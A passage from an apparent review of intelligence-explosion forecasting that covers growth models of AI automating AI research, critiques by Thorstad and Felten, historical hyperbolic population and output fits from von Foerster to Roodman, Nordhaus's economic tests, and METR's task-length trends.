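The exponent λ describes crowding. Two researchers working at once may duplicate each other's work, so economists usually take λ to be at most 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that 100 times as much research effort in a year produces only about a 30-fold speed-up, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.74. Solomonoff, however, thought that a machine n times as large would produce far more than n times as much science, which would put λ above 1. He reasoned that the parts of one large machine could share all their information, while human scientists communicate only slowly in words.

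The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. Growth would then keep slowing, so Jones attributed steady growth to an increasing number of researchers.

AI supplies a different source of researchers. If AI does all the research, the amount of labor is the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Substituting L = CA gives:

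dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With computing power held constant, r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that better software adds research labor faster than ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 16% less time than the last. If β is instead 1, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 19% longer.

A measures efficiency, so this model produces more copies of the same researcher rather than a smarter one. Ord calls the result a labor explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because developers could also use research to make AI more intelligent.

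### How much harder ideas get

The best-known measurement of β comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Moore's law continued over that period because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

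In Jones's equation, this result is evidence for an intelligence explosion, though people often cite it as evidence against one. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort, and in the same 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2 and r is about 1.8. If the chips had been doing the research, rising difficulty would not have stopped progress from accelerating. Other obstacles might have, because chip research also needs factories, which do not multiply when chips get faster.

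Recent work concentrates on software because improving it doesn't require building factories. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI automated all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. In their example, each AI system writes one research paper a month. A certain number of papers doubles the software's efficiency, so twice as many systems can run on the same hardware.

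| Doubling | AI systems at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Progress slows when each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, but reaches an infinite value after eight months when each needs 1.5 times as many. Improvements get harder to find in both cases. The boundary between the two outcomes is at exactly twice as many.

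Eth and Davidson measure the balance by how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. This "return to research" equals λ/β, so it differs from r but is above 1 whenever r is. Most of the estimates they collected come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of planning problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
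| Data needed for learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| GPUs, 2006–2022 | about 5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of the software fields that Epoch AI analyzed, but its range of 0.8 to 2.4 spans the threshold. They raised their best guess to between 1 and 4 to account for improvements the data don't cover, such as fine-tuning and new capabilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past gains had relied on increasing amounts of computing power for experiments. Both adjustments are judgments, and they affect the estimate as much as the data do.

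A return below 1 can still produce rapid change for a while. If the first doubling of software takes a month and the return is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year.

Newer estimates are closer to the threshold than the top of that first range is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

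That result requires software to have a lot of room for improvement. If λ is 1 and the return is 1.9, software must become about 130 times better before the pace of progress rises tenfold. At a return of 1.2, it must become a million times better. Some improvements can also be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two that AI researchers have already made: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

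These estimates assume that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, a better AI adds less to total research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies three quantities: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise AI's capabilities, and how much those capabilities add to research effort. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1. The paper has almost no direct evidence on the last quantity, but a rough calculation from two recent years of progress puts the product below 1 for now.

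### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption that AI's intelligence would keep growing rapidly. He argues that sustained rapid growth is rare, so anyone who predicts machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people needs extraordinary evidence. He expects ideas to get harder to find, the slowest parts of research to hold back the rest, and physical resources to run short. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued for an intelligence explosion by assuming that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, but Thorstad finds no good support for that premise.

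In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, Felten used chess to illustrate linear gains. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for over thirty years, while the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, the rate of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, so intelligence would grow only about as fast as T log T, where T is time. Felten could not prove that machine design works this way, but he thought it very plausible, and he put the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion.

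Growth models already account for part of this objection, because β captures the rising difficulty of ideas. The outcome then depends on whether research labor grows faster than that difficulty. As Ord notes, an Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the chess example is weaker than it looks. More computing power can also be used to run more AI researchers, as well as smarter ones. If λ is not much below 1, a laboratory with twice as many equally able researchers may get nearly twice as much done, even if doubling the computation inside each one would have added little.

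Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to processors. If people must do a tenth of the work at their own pace, research as a whole can speed up at most tenfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds this limit into a growth model. In the long run, research capacity grows at the slower of two rates: the rate at which better software multiplies effective computing power, and the rate at which the limit set by human-only tasks rises as their share shrinks. Abundant copies of AI therefore do not produce an explosion unless AI also keeps taking over the remaining tasks.

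Experiments could be another bottleneck. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest AI systems. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But small experiments may reveal little about methods that work only at a large scale.

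Thorstad's requirement of sustained growth is also stricter than some forecasts need. Solomonoff's needed only a hundredfold gain. But Good said an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine, and estimates on both sides of the threshold do not justify that certainty.

### Improvement in rounds

The equations above treat feedback as continuous, so that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, developers must design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor. Ord examines what happens when improvement comes in such rounds, and calls the length of a round its generation time.

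Suppose each round adds A² to A. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², starting at 1, becomes infinite after one unit of time. If that unit is a six-month round, the version in rounds has merely doubled by then:

| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | 3.3 million | 10.7 trillion |

A grows superexponentially and passes ten trillion in three years. But it is finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that this holds however much each round adds, as long as the generation time does not shrink towards zero.

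A can therefore reach an infinite value only if it grows without bound over successive rounds and the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. In the next table, A doubles every round. The first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, but in the last two columns no round can take less than a month.

| Round | A afterwards | Length without a floor | Finished in month | Length with a one-month floor | Finished in month |
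|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 months | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 months | 18 | 6 months | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 months | 21 | 3 months | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.5 months | 22.5 | 1.5 months | 22.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 23 days | 23.3 | 1 month | 23.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | just under 24 | 1 month | 28.5 |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 minute | just under 24 | 1 month | 38.5 |

Without a floor on the length of a round, A becomes infinite at month 24, but developers would have to complete the twentieth round in a minute. With the floor, growth speeds up for almost two years and then becomes exponential, with A doubling every month. Growth could stay superexponential only if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last, as in the A² example.

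Shrinking doubling times are not enough to show that a singularity lies ahead, because they can come from larger gains per round while the rounds stay the same length. If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and continues in that pattern, growth is superexponential but stays finite.

Ord thinks a floor on generation times is very likely. Some rounds of improvement, such as changing the software an AI agent works with, can already take seconds. But those rounds improve only a small part of the system, so he expects the gains to run out unless the underlying model also improves. Pretraining, the first stage of training a model, takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Eth and Davidson answer that training could become faster. If algorithms made it 30 times as efficient, developers could cut the training time to a third and use the remaining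 tenfold gain to build a larger system. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. This is compatible with Ord's floor, since generation times could fall a long way before reaching it.

Whether growth is singular in the mathematical sense also matters less in practice than it might seem, and it can give the wrong impression of which process would transform the world sooner. Ord compares two loops whose first rounds might each take a year. In the first loop, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds just 1/n. Only the second has a singularity, reaching an infinite value after about a century. But if A starts at 1, the first loop passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in a little over two years, while the second takes more than nine years to add 10.

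Ord's conditions concern all future rounds, so no measurement over a limited period can prove that a singularity is coming or rule one out. Research returns above 1 are evidence of acceleration over the range measured, but they could fall later. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay between research and its effects, and its threshold resembles the one for the spread of an epidemic. Progress starts to amplify itself when a small gain in research ability produces enough further research to outweigh the rising difficulty. That can happen at any level of intelligence, so the threshold need not coincide with brain-equivalent hardware.

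### Four phases and one ceiling

Ord describes an intelligence explosion that ends as an S-curve, with four phases: exponential growth at human speed, superexponential growth, exponential growth at machine speed, and leveling off. The third phase begins when generations cannot get any shorter. Growth is then exponential again if each generation still brings the same percentage gain.

How much the explosion matters depends on how far the ceiling is above the starting capability. The table compares the rounds with a one-month floor to human research that doubles capability once a year. It leaves out the slowdown just below the ceiling.

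| Ceiling, relative to the start | Doublings | At human speed | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 3 | 3 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 million times | 20 | 20 years | 3.2 years |

All three cases are S-curves. With a ceiling at eight times the starting level, progress levels off before generation times reach their floor, and the feedback saves little more than a year. If the ceiling is instead a million times the starting level, the feedback compresses twenty years of progress into about three.

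The evidence on how far software can improve is indirect. Eth and Davidson argue that the ceiling is unlikely to be just above human level, because humans were the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. They also expect that the first AI able to automate AI research will take orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up. If so, more efficient learning must be possible. But neither argument yields an estimate of the ceiling, and the return to research will fall below 1 at some point before software reaches it.

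In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden gave about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. In his summary on the Alignment Forum, Davidson gave about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. Their estimates imply a large but limited acceleration. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of human progress every year.

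## Long-run population and economic data

There is no long record for testing equations that describe AI improving AI, but human history contains a similar feedback loop. More people produce more inventions, and better technology can feed more people. Several researchers have fitted hyperbolas to the resulting growth, and the best known of their forecasts was for 13 November 2026.

### An infinite population in 2026

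In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that a larger population competes harder for food and space, which produces a logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might grow at a higher percentage rate:

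dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Their best estimate of k was 0.99, which makes growth almost exactly proportional to N². The solution is:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87. The curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7%.

The predicted date, 2026.87, had a stated error of 5.5 years either way, which is too wide to identify a particular day. It falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

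Von Foerster and colleagues took the curve more seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last data point. That is true in years, but on the curve, population doubles infinitely many times in those last 69 years. The curve also fails if extended far enough backward, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago.

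They did not expect an infinite population. The paper's closing pages call for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the average family to slightly more than two children. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the doomsday date was tongue in cheek. He says von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to, and believed that complex systems regulate themselves in ways that nobody can predict from past data.

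### When the forecast failed

The table compares the equation with the actual population.

| Year | Equation | Actual | Error | Yearly growth in the equation | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion | 8% too low | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 3.97 billion | 4.45 billion | 11% too low | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.89 billion | 6.15 billion | 12% too high | 3.7% | 1.3% |
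| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.4 times too high | 14% | 1% |

By the autumn of 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people. Even if the equation reached infinity 5.5 years later, on the latest date in the error range, and the other constants stayed the same, it would give 33 billion people in November 2026.

Accounts date the equation's failure differently because they look at different quantities. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reports that the link between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s, and that the equation tracked population closely until the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Newsweek that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993. Willms notes in the conference abstract *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the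 equation's prediction in 1994.

These accounts are compatible. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and fell below the equation's rate in the mid-1970s. But the fast growth of the 1960s had put the total well above the curve, and the curve took another twenty years to catch up. During that time, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was too low, even though its main assumption had already failed.

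Von Foerster's equation rested on the assumption that more people would always mean faster growth. Improvements in medicine, sanitation and food production had cut death rates while birth rates stayed high, but then birth rates fell too. By the 1980s women in developed countries were having too few children to replace the population, and fertility was falling quickly in much of the developing world. Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but less so of the paper, which proposed smaller families as the solution. The paper described them as something society would have great difficulty bringing about, perhaps with taxes or legislation, but in most countries people chose them without being told to.

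### Kremer's account of the feedback

Von Foerster and colleagues had only a loose explanation for the acceleration. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a model of it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from an equation for total output, Y, with the amount of land fixed:

Y = Ap^α

Here A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Kremer then makes two assumptions:

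1. **Technology limits population.** People multiply until income per person, Ap^(α − 1), falls to a fixed subsistence level. If α is two thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
2. **Population drives technology.** Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, gp.

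Together these give:

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

Population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so growth is hyperbolic. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found that yearly growth, in percent, was about 0.52 times the population in billions. Under that rule, the population of 5.3 billion in 1990 would become infinite in about 36 years, or 2026. The rule also implies that today's population should be growing by more than 4% a year.

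Kremer did not forecast either, because a fuller version of the model includes the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that accompanies rising income. If population takes time to respond to better technology, income per person gradually rises above subsistence. Once people are rich enough, further increases in income lower population growth, and the first assumption no longer holds. Kremer's preferred statistical test found little evidence in his data of a break in 1970, and he relied on the economic explanation to argue that the recent slowdown was different from those caused by wars and plagues.

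The rising seas at the end of the last ice age provided another test. From about 10,000 BC they cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed technology faster. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometer, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania may have been as densely populated as Australia, but its people lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and fire-making, and had forgotten how to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer put the chance at 1 in 24 that the four inhabited regions would rank in the same order by technology as by land area through luck alone. But four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available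 to domesticate.

TechSpot reports that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens the association between population and growth. The new points cover a tiny part of the million years but include the largest populations, so they heavily influence the fit. The oldest figures are weak because they rest on sparse archaeological evidence and assumptions about how many people the land could support.

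A single hyperbola probably never described the whole period, either. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that population before 1700 followed a much slower curve, with its singularity in 3130. If that curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. Growth became roughly four times faster around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Population followed a hyperbola with a singularity around 2030 only from then until 2000. A forecaster working before 1700 could therefore have fitted the available data well and still missed the 2030 date by about a thousand years.

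Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations count is already above that, although he fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. A cutoff keeps his new curve finite, but its forecast, like the old one's, depends on a mathematical form continuing to hold while people's behavior is changing.

### From population to world output

When population growth slowed, total economic output kept growing, because each person produced more. Output may therefore be a better measure of humanity's capacity to innovate. The economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) extended estimates of world output back a million years. He inferred ancient incomes from population growth, so his early figures mostly reflect population, and fits to them are not independent of Kremer's.

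The economist Robin Hanson, who had questioned Moravec's forecast, doubted that this history was one smooth acceleration. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides it into three periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Doublings of output during the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
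| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

Hanson's model missed the data by 1.7% on average, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. If the next growth mode speeds up growth by about as much as past modes did, world output will double every one to two weeks. The start date of that mode is much less certain. An earlier version of the model, with four modes, gave sample dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066, depending on which past mode the current one resembles. Hanson's preferred version gave 1976 and 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000. He concluded only that a new mode might arrive within a century, if one is possible at all.

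The doubling time looks precise, but it is based on very few cases. Hanson had two transitions between economic modes, and a third only if the evolution of larger animal brains counts as an earlier mode. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is also an extrapolation, because Hanson placed the world in the middle of a slow transition towards it. His equation implies growth of a little over 5% a year in the first two decades of this century, which would have multiplied output about 2.7 times between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled.

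David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, kept the single hyperbola but added chance. In the model of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, world output, Y, follows:

dY/dt = sY^(1 + B) + δY + random shocks

The δ term covers depreciation, and the shocks represent events such as plagues and wars. In the notation of the AI models, r is 1 + B. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so doubling output raises the main part of the growth rate by 46%. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and there was almost no chance that output would never explode. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

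The date depends on the data.

| Data | Median date of infinite value |
|---|---|
| World output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 |
| The same, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| DeLong's output series, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World output from a million years ago, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2175 |

Nineteen more years of data moved the projected explosion from 2031 to 2047, so it was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. The population date moved further, from von Foerster's 2026 to 2175 in a similar model, mainly because fertility fell.

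In Roodman's hindcasts, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the simulated outcomes, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. The model's shocks are independent, but its actual errors come in long runs. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of economic forecasts, argued that correcting for this would delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years, because the economy is now in a run of slow growth.

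In a less technical essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman interprets the infinities as a sign that the human system is unstable and could either surge or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output. When he added a natural resource that economic activity uses up, output in one simulation shot upward and then fell to zero. He also argues that constant growth needs as much explanation as acceleration. Economists' standard models produce constant growth only because they assume that some input, such as population, grows at a constant rate.

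Davidson (2021) offers an explanation for both patterns in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* For most of the last 10,000 years, higher output led to more people, more capital and more technology, and all three raised output further. The demographic transition then broke the link from output to population, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. On this account, growth stopped being hyperbolic because that link broke, so Roodman's extrapolation to 2047 is hard to defend unless something restores it. AI could do so if it replaced human workers, because companies can use higher output to build more machines. A forecaster who expects this relies on the feedback models for AI, and the long historical curve adds little support.

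### A hyperbola in Kurzweil's milestones

Modis fitted a logistic to his milestones, and Kurzweil used the same list as evidence of exponential acceleration. The historian Andrey Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, shows that it fits a hyperbola better. Using Modis's measure of change, expressed as y milestones per year, he finds:

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

This gives about one milestone per thousand years around the time of Christ and one per century around 1829. Kurzweil's book contained both the milestone chart and an explanation of mathematical singularities, but he did not notice that the chart contained one.

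The curve has an R² of 0.999, but it describes a simple pattern in which each interval is about half as long as the one before. If that pattern had continued after the Internet milestone of 1995, the next milestones would fall in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Korotayev expects change to slow after 2029 instead of exploding, and cites the similar date from von Foerster's equation as evidence of a common law of development. But population stopped following von Foerster's equation decades before the predicted singularity, so the similar dates give little reason to expect a turning point in 2029.

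### Nordhaus's tests

A forecaster can also look for signs of an explosion in current economic data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) asks whether rapid improvement in computing could speed up the whole economy. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

In his model, the answer depends on how easily businesses can replace labor with information capital, such as computers and software. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, labor remains a bottleneck, and better computers eventually make little difference. If it is above 1, production shifts towards capital until almost all income goes to its owners. The growth rate of output then approaches:

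h + sce^(ht)

Here h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s is the share of output that people save and invest, and c is a constant. Growth keeps accelerating but stays finite at every date, so the model has no finite-time singularity, despite the paper's title. With an elasticity of 1.25 and computers improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also grow explosively, even though labor's share of income shrinks towards zero.

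Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to US data.

| Test | If an explosion were near | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between labor and capital | elasticity above 1 | close to 1 | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | rising | peaked in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | failed |
| Capital's share of income | rising towards 100% | up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | passed |
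| Capital relative to output | rising ever faster | falling slowly since 1960 | failed |
| Information capital's share of all capital | rising towards 100% | rising, though the share of computers had recently fallen | passed |
| Unmeasured progress in computing | faster productivity growth in industries that use computers | no broad increase | failed |

Two of the six tests passed, and Nordhaus considered both results only weakly positive. Extending the rise in capital's share puts the explosion around 2100, and extending the rise in information capital puts it more than a century away. He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods whose prices fall quickly, which would raise growth without causing a singularity. Across 89 categories of US spending, the shift went slightly the other way and reduced growth by about 0.1% a year.

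Other summaries give different counts because Nordhaus changed the tests between versions. *Are we approaching the singularity?* lists two tests that the 2017 version leaves out: whether capital goods are getting cheaper at an increasing rate, and whether wage growth is rising. Neither was happening. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog about the 2015 draft, counts four failures in six tests, and Futurism counts two passes in seven.

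The tests are good evidence that computing had not set off an economic explosion by the mid-2010s, but weaker evidence about the timing of a later one. Nordhaus calculated both dates by assuming that capital will keep gaining at its past pace, whereas in his simulation growth accelerates. His data also end before the recent surge in spending on AI. That spending should raise information capital's share, but an economy can pass that test by buying many computers, even if they don't make it more productive. Rising productivity growth would be more informative, though it could have other causes. If AI systems improved their own software within a few months, the effects might appear inside AI companies well before they appeared in national statistics.

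Still, Nordhaus was right to examine the processes behind growth. Von Foerster's curve fitted nineteen centuries of population estimates, and for forty years after its publication it stayed within about 12% of the actual population at each census decade. But the forecast failed once people began to have fewer children, a change that appeared in the birth rate before it appeared in the total population. For AI, the equivalent of the birth rate is the amount that each generation of systems adds to the research behind the next. A curve of AI capability could stay on its forecast path for years after that contribution had stopped growing. It could also climb above the path, as population did after 1700, if the contribution grew faster than before.

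## Trends in the length of tasks AI can do

Forecasters can avoid estimating the brain's computing power by measuring what AI systems can do. But most tests of AI have a maximum score of 100%, so scores level off near the top even if ability is still growing exponentially. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a scale with no maximum: the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take people.

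### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Experts estimate the length of tasks that lack reliable human times. AI agents then attempt each task several times. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

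AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to that decline:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long. Recent systems have a shallower slope. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about one hour at 80%. This logistic curve describes one system at one date, so its shape is not evidence about whether progress over the years follows an S-curve.

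A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish much faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, so someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

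### The trend and its revisions

METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed that the time horizon of the best available systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

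| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| January 2026 tasks | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest systems. But growth since 2023 looked faster on the new tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of this acceleration comes from the change in tasks. However, the doubling time also shortens from left to right within each row, where the tasks stay the same.

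Even the exponential forecast soon looked too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had written the Bio Anchors report and now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured system then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by December. By early March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours or so, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the system, and people had completed only five of its 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

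METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the estimated doubling time to about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months.

The update also included open-ended work that a program can't score, and AI did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its researchers did not consider any of the designs useful. The systems also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR's rating for designing tests rose from "clearly below the bar" for the best systems a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

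One probable reason for the gap is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards an AI for successful attempts. It works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. AI would need both kinds of ability to sustain the feedback in an intelligence explosion, unless people kept supplying the judgment. A doubling time of 3.6 months therefore describes only part of what AI would need to take over AI research. METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks whose results are hard to check.

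### A sigmoid through the same points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic S-curve to METR's original estimates for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. METR had concluded from its own fit that any inflection lay far in the future.

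The sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues had a mean squared error of 27, while METR's exponential had one of 340. The units are minutes squared, so the sigmoid typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They chose their sigmoid to minimize errors in minutes, whereas METR chose its exponential to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so scoring both curves in minutes favors the sigmoid.

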